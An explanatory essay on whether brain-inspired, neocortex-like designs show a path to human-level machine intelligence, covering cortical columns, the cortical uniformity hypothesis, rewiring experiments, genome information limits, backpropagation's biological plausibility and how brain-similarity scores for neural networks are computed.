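# Do Brain-Inspired Architectures Show the Path to Human-Level Machine Intelligence?

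## What are neocortex-like models, and what could they tell us about machine intelligence?

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and it carries out most of the processing behind perception, language and planning. A neocortex-like model is a computer program whose designers copied some part of the neocortex's organisation to try to reproduce its abilities. The best-known advocate of this approach is Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring before turning to brain research at Numenta. He believes the neocortex is the right guide to human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

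Most of today's AI runs on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, rather than on neocortex-like models. Researchers disagree about how much these networks owe to the brain or resemble it. Whether the comparison matters depends on the kind of resemblance and on what one wants to infer from it.

### The neocortex and the structures beneath it

In Guy Kawasaki's podcast interview *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins says the human neocortex would be about the size of a dinner napkin and two and a half millimetres thick if spread flat. He says it makes up 70 per cent of the brain, while *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives a range of 75 to 84 per cent of the brain's mass or volume, depending on the study.

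Its share of the brain's neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals, is much smaller. Mahon puts this share at roughly 15 to 25 per cent in mammals, and the human number at 12 to 16 billion cells. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. In an extreme case, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human total, and found 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum. A count for the whole brain is therefore a poor guide to intelligence, and even the human count is uncertain. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reanalysed those four with five from another study and concluded that the data support only a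 range of 61 to 99 billion.

The sheet has six layers, which differ in the size, shape and density of their cells. Signals from the senses arrive through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and enter mainly at layer four. Cells there pass them up to layers two and three, which exchange signals with other parts of the neocortex and send a strong connection down to layer five. Some cells in layers five and six carry output to structures below the neocortex, as far as the spinal cord. Most connections, however, come from within the cortex. Even in layer four, fewer than a tenth of incoming connections come from the thalamus, according to *An FPGA-Based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator*, which describes a hardware model of the cortex. The wiring is also dense. Mahon cites an estimate of about 20,000 synapses, or connections from other cells, on a single upper-layer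 neuron in the human temporal lobe.

The neocortex is also organised vertically. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the touch area of a cat's neocortex. Cells along one vertical track responded to stimulation of the skin's surface, while cells along another responded to stimulation of deeper tissue. Mountcastle called these vertical blocks cortical columns and estimated that they were about half a millimetre wide. *Columnar connectome*, a paper on how columns connect, gives a figure of tens of thousands of neurons per column. Narrower chains of about 100 cells, called minicolumns, run through all the layers. Hawkins estimates that a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns and treats each one as a complete system for modelling the world, although neuroscientists dispute whether columns have a common function.

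Besides the thalamus, the structures beneath the neocortex include the hippocampus (which stores memories of events and places), the basal ganglia (which help to select actions), the amygdala (important in fear), and the hypothalamus and brainstem (which handle hunger, breathing and reflexes). Hawkins calls the neocortex the "new brain" and the rest of the brain the "old brain". On his account, the old brain runs bodily functions, emotions and basic behaviours, while the new brain builds a model of the world and does the thinking. He told Kawasaki that the neocortex cannot move a muscle directly and has to act through the older structures. A person can decide to hold their breath, but the old brain soon overrides the decision.

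Many neuroscientists reject this division as too neat. Whether it is right still matters a good deal, because if intelligence resides in the neocortex alone, engineers can build an intelligent machine without modeling most of the brain.

### Artificial neural networks

The first artificial neural network was a theory of the nervous system. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as an on/off switch and argued that a network of such switches can perform simple logical calculations (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). Modern networks still connect simple units, but the units pass each other a range of values rather than only on or off. Training sets the strength of each connection, called its weight.

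A single unit is enough to show how. Suppose it has two inputs, 1 and 2, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) = 1.1

It then applies an activation function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so here the output stays at 1.1. Suppose the right answer was 1.5. The error is 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, and training adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that came through it:

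new weight = old weight + (learning rate × error × input)

The learning rate is a small number that the programmer chooses. At 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.4 × 1) = 0.54 and the second to 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.4 × 2) = 0.38. The same inputs now give 0.54 + 0.76 = 1.30, and the error has halved to 0.2. The rule comes from calculus. If we measure the mistake as half the square of the error, the rule changes the weights in the direction that shrinks the mistake fastest.

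Large networks repeat this step over huge numbers of examples, with billions of weights arranged in many layers. Most of their units are in the middle layers, where there is no right answer to compare their output with. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates an error for each of these units by working backwards from the output. If a middle unit feeds an active output unit through a weight of 2, it receives twice that unit's error, and if it feeds several units, it adds up the errors it receives from each. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) points out that a deep network with activation functions can serve as a general-purpose function approximator. Without those functions, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

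A transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. It splits text into short pieces. At each of many layers, it computes how relevant the other pieces are to each piece and mixes in information from them accordingly. Its basic training task is to predict the next piece of text.

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers, and training adjusts its behaviour to earn more of that reward. An early system from DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, learned to play the video game Pong from the 20,000 pixels on the screen. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, that the system could not win a single point for what felt like months, then began to win points and eventually whole games.

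### Three levels of resemblance

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr thought the problem mattered most. In a 1982 passage that Pillow (2024) quotes, he compared trying to explain perception by studying only neurons to trying to explain how birds fly by studying feathers.

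The same scheme applies to the ways a machine can resemble a brain. An ordinary image classifier takes in a whole photograph of a coffee cup at once and outputs the label "cup". It performs the same task as a person who recognises the cup, and designers can achieve this resemblance without knowing anything about the brain.

Hawkins's group also focuses on the algorithm. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a design whose repeating part, the learning module, stands in for a cortical column. Each module receives input from only a small patch of an object, records what it senses at a position in the object's coordinate system, and then moves its sensor elsewhere, much as a person can identify a cup in the dark by running one finger over it. Several modules working at once can vote on what the object is. At the level of physical parts, the group sees no need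 to simulate the electrical spikes of real neurons, and it will depart from biology wherever ordinary engineering works better.

The hardware cortex simulator, by contrast, is designed more to resemble the cortex's structure than to perform tasks such as recognising a cup. Its basic building block is a minicolumn of 100 simulated neurons.

Resemblance in the algorithm is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody has settled which algorithm the neocortex runs. Clay and colleagues have implemented a theory of the neocortex. If that theory is wrong, their system may still work, but it will be less brain-like than it looks.

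*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review by four DeepMind researchers, also treats the task and the algorithm as the levels worth learning from. It contrasts this approach with efforts such as the Blue Brain Project, which set out to mimic neural circuits in detail.

### Three inferences from the brain

The most modest conclusion that people draw from the brain is that human-level intelligence is physically possible, since brains are physical objects and produce it. Hassabis and colleagues call the human brain "the only existing proof" of this. The brain also gives an idea of how much energy and computation are enough for such intelligence. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a paper on linking brains to computer networks, gives the brain's power as 15 to 25 watts, and cites estimates of its raw computing power that run from 10^13 to 10^16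 operations a second. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours in a year. The energy figure is therefore fairly well known, while the computation figure is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Both figures cover only the running of a brain, and not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced its design.

A bolder conclusion is that copying the brain's design is a good way to build an intelligent machine. Hassabis and colleagues argue that the space of possible designs is vast and that very few are likely to work, so it makes sense to study the brain, which does. They expect neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to help engineers decide which existing ones to keep working on. If a method performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, they would put more effort into it before giving up. They still describe biological plausibility as "a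 guide, not a strict requirement". In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues make the stronger claim that faster progress in AI requires investment in basic research where the two fields meet. The group includes Hawkins and the deep-learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

The blueprint is an empirical bet that could fail. Etter, who favours it, acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build machines based on neuroscience, and suggests that the failures often reflect gaps in our understanding of the brain. That may well be right, but someone could use the same explanation to excuse any failure.

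The boldest conclusion is that a machine cannot reach human level without some particular feature of the brain. Numenta's forum notice *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum* credits Hawkins with identifying three features of biological intelligence that are "essential for building intelligent machines", one of them the integration of sensing with movement. An interview with Hawkins in *MIT Technology Review*, which Choe Lab (2021) shared for a seminar, has a related claim about researchers as its headline, "We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain". Such claims are much easier to refute than a blueprint, because one human-level machine built without the feature, or by people who did not understand the brain, would be enough.

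The existence proof requires a machine to match the brain only in the task it performs. The blueprint, as Hassabis and colleagues present it, is mainly about algorithms. Claims that a feature of the brain is necessary can concern any level, and people have made them about physical parts, learning methods and emotions.

Each conclusion can hold without the others, as three narrower tasks show. In chess, only the existence proof held. Garry Kasparov's brain showed that champion-level play was possible on about 20 watts. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, combined hand-written rules of thumb with brute-force search. It did not follow the brain's design or have anything like a grandmaster's intuition.

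The brain helped only as a blueprint in finding the shape of a protein. No one can work out the shape by thought alone, so brains could not show that the task was possible or how much computation it would take. DeepMind's AlphaFold did it with a neural network, a design based at least loosely on the brain. Yet the network was not indispensable, because laboratories had already spent fifty years determining such shapes by experiment.

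To multiply numbers of any length, a machine needs one thing brains have, a memory for intermediate results. But having what brains have is not sufficient, since nobody can multiply two million-digit numbers in their head. Clay and colleagues would also leave large multiplications to calculators.

Hassabis was a student when Deep Blue played Kasparov. He came away more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak five languages and drive a car, and thought the machine was missing something. A feature that chess does not need might still be essential to doing everything a person can do. We cannot identify these features from the brain alone, because a single working example does not show which features its intelligence depends on and which evolution happened to leave in place.

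## Does the neocortex run one general learning algorithm?

According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, all areas of the neocortex run roughly the same learning algorithm on different inputs. Hawkins thinks an adult's neocortex contains a huge amount of detail about faces, grammar and arithmetic, all learned through one fairly simple procedure. That would make it complicated in the same way as a neural network, which can have billions of weights that do very different jobs even though the rule that adjusts them fits on one line.

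If the neocortex runs one general learning algorithm, an engineer who worked out how the patch for one fingertip learns would have the core of a machine that could also learn to see, speak and do mathematics. If it doesn't, the engineer would have only a machine for touch, and would have to start again for the next area. The algorithm might also be very short. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, describes a memory procedure that takes 50 lines of code, and conjectures that the neocortex and the cerebellum both run variants of it.

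### Mountcastle's proposal

The idea goes back to Mountcastle, who discovered cortical columns. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that small circuits do a qualitatively similar job in every area of the neocortex. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", in a passage reproduced on Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* page. An area handles movement or touch because of where its connections lead.

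Hawkins took from this essay that all areas share a common algorithm. As Information Philosopher points out, "algorithm" is Hawkins's word, and Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function. The difference matters because two circuits can filter and amplify signals in much the same way and still learn by different procedures. Mountcastle also became more cautious. His review *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997) allows circuits in different parts of the neocortex to differ in cell types, connections and mode of processing. In 2003 he wrote of "different intrinsic operations in different cortical areas", a remark that appears in a chapter of *The Human Brain Evolving*. Hawkins therefore defends a stronger claim than Mountcastle's later view.

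Hawkins's first argument is anatomical. Areas for sight, touch and language have the same layers, the same main cell types and much the same wiring. He admits that the proportions of cells vary and that a few areas have a cell type found nowhere else, but he considers these differences small.

He also argues from the speed of evolution. The human neocortex grew to its present size within a few million years, which was probably too short for evolution to invent separate machinery for several new abilities but long enough to make more copies of an existing circuit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a compatible point in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Zador notes that the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place when the first placental mammals appeared about 100 million years ago, and that there is no evidence that the human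 brain uses any fundamental principle a mouse's brain lacks. People also write software and prove theorems, which none of their distant ancestors did, so evolution cannot have prepared a special area for either.

These arguments are suggestive but not strong. The human cerebellum and thalamus also grew, so growth was not unique to the neocortex. Evolution could also have altered the copies slightly, and those changes may have been enough for language. People's ability to learn programming shows that some human learning is very general, but not that every area of the neocortex learns in the same way.

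### Vision in the auditory cortex

A more direct test is to give an area the wrong input from birth and see what develops. The biologist Gerald Schneider found a way to do this in hamsters. After he damaged a visual centre in the midbrain of newborns, nerve fibres from the eyes grew into parts of the thalamus that normally receive little or no visual input. Later researchers also cut the fibres that carry sound or touch signals to the thalamus. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, this made the fibres from the eyes form robust new connections in the thalamic relays for hearing or touch.

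Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth. They removed the midbrain centre and cut off auditory input to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The operation left the pathway from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex alone. Fibres from the thalamus had not yet grown into the cortex at that age, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes from the start.

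When the ferrets were adults, the team showed them striped patterns at various angles and imaged the activity on the surface of the cortex. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at one angle. Neighbouring neurons respond best to similar angles, and in some places these angles run in a circle around a point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex developed the same features. Its neurons were as sharply tuned as those in a normal visual cortex, but their layout was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in a normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the patterns.

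The wiring inside the cortex had changed too. A tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 clusters of connected cells in a normal visual cortex and about four in a normal auditory cortex. In the rewired auditory cortex it revealed 12, though they were larger than those in the visual cortex. The surgeons had not touched these connections, so the visual input must have shaped them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that input guides how the cortex develops, but only "within limits".

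A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could use this pathway. Researchers rewired one side of the brain, trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, and then placed lights where only the rewired pathway could detect them. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights, and could tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though less well than with normal vision. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could no longer detect the lights.

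In their review *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that brain areas do not take on new functions. They accept these results but reject the usual interpretation. They point out that detecting a light needs only a generic ability to pick out a signal and does not use the map of angles. The auditory cortex may have coped with visual input because its architecture was already much like that of the visual cortex. They consider it an open question whether the same would happen if surgeons sent visual input to the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and has a different architecture.

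This criticism weakens the case for cortical uniformity less than it first appears to. Makin and Krakauer dispute that an area can switch from one computation to another, but if all areas run the same algorithm, none of them needs to. They argue instead that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on any input, which is close to Mountcastle's proposal applied to part of the neocortex. The ferret experiments support that proposal for sight and hearing, but they provide very little evidence about planning and language, the abilities an engineer would most like to get from the same algorithm.

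### Blind readers and deaf cats

People who are blind from birth provide a similar natural experiment. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one study, blind people made twice as many errors reading Braille when magnetic pulses disrupted brain activity at the back of the head. Hawkins concludes from such evidence that cortical tissue is general-purpose.

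Makin and Krakauer give several reasons for doubt. Pulses over the visual cortex disturbed reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. The effects of such pulses spread beyond their target, and another study found that they also impair the processing of word meanings, so the errors may have had little to do with touch. Later work found most of the unusual activity in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas also keep their specialities. For example, one that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of hand shapes in blind people.

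Their most striking evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts. After surgeons removed the cataracts, children as old as 12 could see some things immediately and were even subject to an illusion in which converging lines distort apparent length. This would be hard to explain if touch and hearing had taken over the children's visual cortex.

In deaf cats, a patch of auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds can help to locate things by sight, but it cannot replace the visual cortex. Some deaf cats are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. They lost this advantage when researchers cooled the patch, which temporarily switches it off. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference to their vision. Cooling a particular visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to do a visual task.

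A defender of uniformity can reply that every area runs the same algorithm and that each area's role comes from its connections. This is consistent with everything above and with Mountcastle's original idea. But if so, much of the explanation lies in the brain's inborn wiring plan rather than in the algorithm, and an engineer would need to discover both.

### Differences between areas, and doubts about columns

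Anatomists can easily tell areas of the neocortex apart, and one study distinguished 180 of them. The primary visual cortex has a thick layer four, for example, while the motor cortex has hardly any. The ferret tracings show that even two sensory areas normally differ in their internal wiring.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, treats such differences as settings of one algorithm. In his view, genes determine which areas connect to which and adjust quantities such as how fast an area learns, but the underlying procedure is the same. Engineers do something similar when they train two networks of different sizes by the same method. The suggestion is reasonable, but the number of settings has to be small. With enough settings, almost any two procedures would count as versions of one algorithm, and no observation could prove the hypothesis wrong.

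The idea of the column has weaker support than the broader idea of uniformity. Responses to touch change abruptly from one column to the next, but stained tissue shows no boundary at those points. Mountcastle tried to solve this problem by proposing the narrower minicolumn, whose vertical connections were supposed to be stronger than its horizontal ones. Better methods produced evidence against this too. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* reproduces a tracing of neurons in a cat's visual cortex in which 90 per cent of the synapses are with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre from the minicolumn.

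Fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the concept, attributes their conclusion to conflicting evidence, vague definitions and comparisons between species. The best-studied columns are stripes of visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye. Tree shrews lack them, according to *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system*, and in squirrel monkeys they vary between animals and even within one animal. If some animals see without these stripes, the stripes may be a by-product of how the visual cortex grows.

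Cortical uniformity could still be true, because a continuous sheet could run the same procedure everywhere without separate units. These doubts count against Hawkins's more specific theory that each column models the world by itself. Software modules that stand in for columns may still be good engineering, but the neuroscience supports them less than the name suggests.

### The old brain and the new brain

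Even a perfectly uniform neocortex would not be intelligent by itself. Besides relaying sensory input, the thalamus carries signals between areas of the neocortex. Parkinson's disease, which deprives the basal ganglia of dopamine, can slow thinking as well as movement, and damage to the cerebellum can impair planning and language. The hippocampus is the clearest case. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison could still converse and reason, but he formed almost no new memories of events for the rest of his life.

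This dependence is one objection to Hawkins's division between old brain and new brain. The other concerns evolution. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), reject the popular picture of evolution adding new layers on top of a reptile's brain. All vertebrates have the same main brain regions, which changed differently in different lineages. The neocortex is the mammalian version of part of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and crocodiles have a well-developed pallium too.

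Byrnes accepts these objections but thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He proposes dividing the brain by how its parts get their content rather than by their age. His learning subsystem consists of the parts that start with no useful content, like a network with random weights, and learn during life. It includes the neocortex, hippocampus and amygdala, along with portions of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The hypothalamus and brainstem belong to a mostly innate steering subsystem that supplies drives and reflexes. The learning subsystem need not be recent, and Byrnes traces simple versions of it back to the earliest vertebrates.

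This revision deals with both objections, since it drops the claim about age and groups the neocortex with most of the structures that support it. But it makes the engineering harder, because the hippocampus, basal ganglia and cerebellum have circuits quite unlike those of the neocortex and may well need their own algorithms. The revision also assumes that the learning subsystem starts out with no useful content, which is hard to reconcile with much of what newborn animals can do.

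### What fits in a genome

Zador approached the question of innate knowledge by counting bits. A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters (or base pairs, since each is paired with a partner that adds no information):

3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

That is about 0.75 gigabytes. Zador rounds it up to one, roughly an hour of streaming video.

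Now suppose the genome contained a complete list of the brain's connections. For each synapse, the list would have to name the neuron at the other end. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 yes-or-no choices, because 2^37 is a little more than 10^11. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, the brain has 10^14 synapses:

10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The list would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the whole genome were used to store it. It would still be far too long under other assumptions. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, which shortens the list, but even if each neuron could connect only to its nearest 10,000 neighbours, specifying each synapse would take more than 13 bits and the list would be over 200,000 times too long. A list for the neocortex alone, with 16 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron, would be about 90,000 times too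 long.

The small worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the same kind of list would need nine bits per synapse, or about 63,000 bits. The list would fit easily in the worm's genome, and the wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next.

Human genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and rules can be very short. In Zador's example, a single rule connects every neuron in a grid to its four nearest neighbours, however many neurons there are. Repeating one circuit across the whole neocortex would likewise require less genetic information, and Zador takes the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex as a sign that evolution did something like this. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up that modelled evolution and learning as nested processes, also found that encoding a network's wiring in a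 small "genome" favours simple, reusable circuits.

But the argument shows only that the genome can't list every connection. The genome could still encode many rules specific to one area or one behaviour. One per cent of it is 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes, which is more than twice the plain text of *War and Peace*. A general learning algorithm might take up a tiny fraction of that, leaving room for thousands of special instructions.

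Zador uses the argument to support innate structure. He believes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

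These examples would refute cortical uniformity only if they showed detailed innate knowledge inside the neocortex itself. Turtles have no neocortex. The plan of a burrow could be in the brainstem or hypothalamus. An innate preference for faces could come from a crude detector below the neocortex that directs a baby's gaze, after which the neocortex learns about faces by ordinary means. In *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, Byrnes himself wondered how a uniform neocortex could be compatible with human instincts for language and intuitive physics. The face-selective area is the best candidate for detailed innate knowledge in the neocortex, but Zador describes even that as a scaffold, which experience then fills with particular faces.

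### Intelligence without a neocortex

Birds have no six-layered neocortex, and most of the neurons in their pallium sit in clusters. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs, and ravens can plan for a later exchange. Brain size is a poor guide here, because birds pack their neurons very tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues found in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) that parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains.

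The bird forebrain is also more like the mammalian neocortex than it looks. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020), Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory parts of the pallium, they found a repeating, column-like circuit crossed at right angles by long-range connections, much as in mammals.

Birds and mammals could have inherited this design from their last common ancestor, more than 300 million years ago, or evolved it separately. Three comparisons published in *Science* in 2025 point mostly to separate evolution. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice, and found that circuits with matching functions grow from neurons that form at different times and in different regions of the embryo. Zaremba and colleagues compared which genes are active in the brain cells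 of chickens, mice and reptiles. The animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp activity, but their excitatory neurons had diverged in much of the pallium. Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off, and also found that inhibitory neurons had changed little. However, they found that one group of excitatory neurons in chickens still resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

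These results fit the idea that a repeated circuit is a good way to build a flexible brain, since something like it seems to have evolved twice. They are not direct evidence of a shared algorithm, because similar wiring can support different kinds of learning, and the cell comparisons used chickens rather than tool-making birds such as crows. But the behaviour of crows shows that tool-making and planning do not require six layers or the particular excitatory cells that fill them in mammals, so an engineer copying the neocortex can probably leave those out.

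## How alike are artificial neural networks and the neocortex?

The artificial neural networks behind today's AI lack the six layers of the neocortex and most of its cell types, and as far as anyone can tell, they learn by a different method. Yet when researchers show a network and a brain the same photographs or sentences, activity in the network predicts a good part of the activity in the brain. How alike the two are therefore depends on whether we compare their mechanisms or their responses. Researchers can measure how similar the responses are, so they can also check whether networks become more brain-like as they become more capable.

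### Spikes, feedback, attention and memory

A neuron sends spikes, brief electrical pulses of roughly equal size, while an artificial unit passes on a number such as 1.1. Researchers usually interpret that number as a firing rate, in spikes per second, which leaves out the timing of individual spikes. Etter describes inhibitory cells that keep groups of cortical neurons firing in rhythm, at up to about 120 cycles a second. Standard artificial networks lack this timing, which may help the brain combine features and route signals between areas.

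A biological neuron generally either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them, whereas an artificial unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. According to Etter, artificial networks with this biological constraint train just as efficiently as those without it, as long as inhibition keeps the excitatory signals centred and on a standard scale.

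Artificial networks and the neocortex differ more in their use of feedback. Higher areas of the visual cortex send many connections back to lower ones, so the brain's first interpretation of an image can change how the lower areas process it. In an ordinary image classifier, signals run only from input to output. A transformer also works in one direction for each word it produces, although that word then becomes part of the input for the next. A few networks do contain loops, such as CORnet-S, a vision network modeled on the visual areas of the primate brain.

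Attention in a transformer is less like human attention than the shared name suggests. Human attention gives some information priority over the rest, as when someone follows one voice at a party. A transformer's attention step weighs how relevant other pieces of text are to the one being processed. Both select information, but a transformer can use the exact wording of thousands of earlier sentences, while a human reader mostly remembers the gist.

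The two also differ in when they learn. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that animals learn over seconds, hours and years, whereas a large language model has one long training run and is then used with its weights fixed. The model can use a new word from a conversation because the conversation is part of its input, but the word leaves no trace in its weights. Developers can save notes for the model to read later, which gives it a memory of sorts. Further training is riskier because it tends to degrade what the model learned before. The brain consolidates the day's memories during sleep with little damage to older ones.

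### Backpropagation and the brain

Neuroscientists doubt that the brain passes errors backwards as backpropagation does. A chain of two weights, with no activation functions, is enough to show why. Let the input be 1, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 2:

output = 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1

If the right answer is 2, the output's error is 1, and the middle unit's error is 1 × 2 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become:

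first weight = 0.5 + (0.1 × 2 × 1) = 0.7

second weight = 2 + (0.1 × 1 × 0.5) = 2.05

The output is now 1.435, and the error has fallen from 1 to 0.565.

The difficult step is calculating the middle unit's error. A synapse carries signals one way, so a brain would need a second connection running back to the middle neuron. That connection would need a strength of exactly 2, and would have to change to 2.05 when the forward connection did. This is the weight transport problem, and no one has found a mechanism in the brain that solves it. Etter also objects that every layer's error depends on the output of the whole network, and that the method separates training from use, whereas brains do not.

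Experiments suggest that a synapse changes mainly in response to signals present there, namely the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemicals such as dopamine that reach many cells at once. Dopamine seems to signal that things went better or worse than expected. But because many neurons receive the same signal, it does not indicate which of them contributed to the success, so Etter doubts that dopamine alone can direct learning.

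Researchers have proposed several ways for a brain to approximate backpropagation. The most surprising is feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. The forward weights can adapt to make this feedback useful. Suppose the backward weight in the example is −0.5 instead of 2. The middle unit's error then has the wrong sign, so the first weight falls and the output's error grows to about 3.4. But once the first weight drops below zero, the same rule starts to push the second weight down too. After about 30 steps both weights are negative, near −1.90 and −1.06, and their product is almost exactly 2, the right answer.

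A related method, sign symmetry, requires only that each backward weight have the same sign as the corresponding forward weight. In some cases it comes close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which networks sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Target propagation sends back a desired level of activity for each layer instead of an error, and each layer then adjusts its own weights to get closer to that level. Etter also describes a circuit that could control when synapses change. One type of inhibitory cell normally blocks signals in the upper branches of a neuron, and a second type can silence the first when something important happens.

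No one has shown that the brain uses any of these methods. They do show that deep networks can learn without exact backpropagation, which weakens the inference that, because the brain cannot run backpropagation, it must learn in some entirely different way. Two systems that learn differently could also develop similar internal responses, which brain-similarity scores are meant to measure.

### How researchers score similarity

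A brain-similarity score measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Researchers show the same stimuli to the network and to people or animals whose brains they are recording. They then fit a linear map, which predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units, and test it on stimuli left out of the fitting. Finally, they divide the result by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could get, given that a neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus.

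Part of the brain data in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) came from 256 electrodes in two visual areas of monkeys that looked at 2,560 images. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted the map on 90 per cent of the images, tested it on the other 10 per cent, and repeated this ten times.

Here is an invented example with two network units, A and B, and one neuron. Suppose the fitting stage finds that the best prediction of the neuron's response, in spikes per second, is 10 × A + 5 × B. The researchers then try four new images:

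| New image | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 30 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If the noise ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

The numbers 10 and 5 came from the fitting, not the network. Real maps contain far more fitted numbers. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared over 600 vision models in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, using linear maps with an average of 230 million fitted numbers. Testing on new stimuli guards against a map that has only memorised the old ones, but a good score still depends on both the network and the map.

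### The early results

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects respond to images much as neurons do in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recall that this caused such excitement because a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their activity. It seemed that engineers would explain biological vision as a by-product of building better vision systems.

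A similar result for language followed in 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. According to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the best model, GPT-2 XL, accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variation in one set. Models better at predicting the next word also tended to score higher. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain understands language partly by predicting it.

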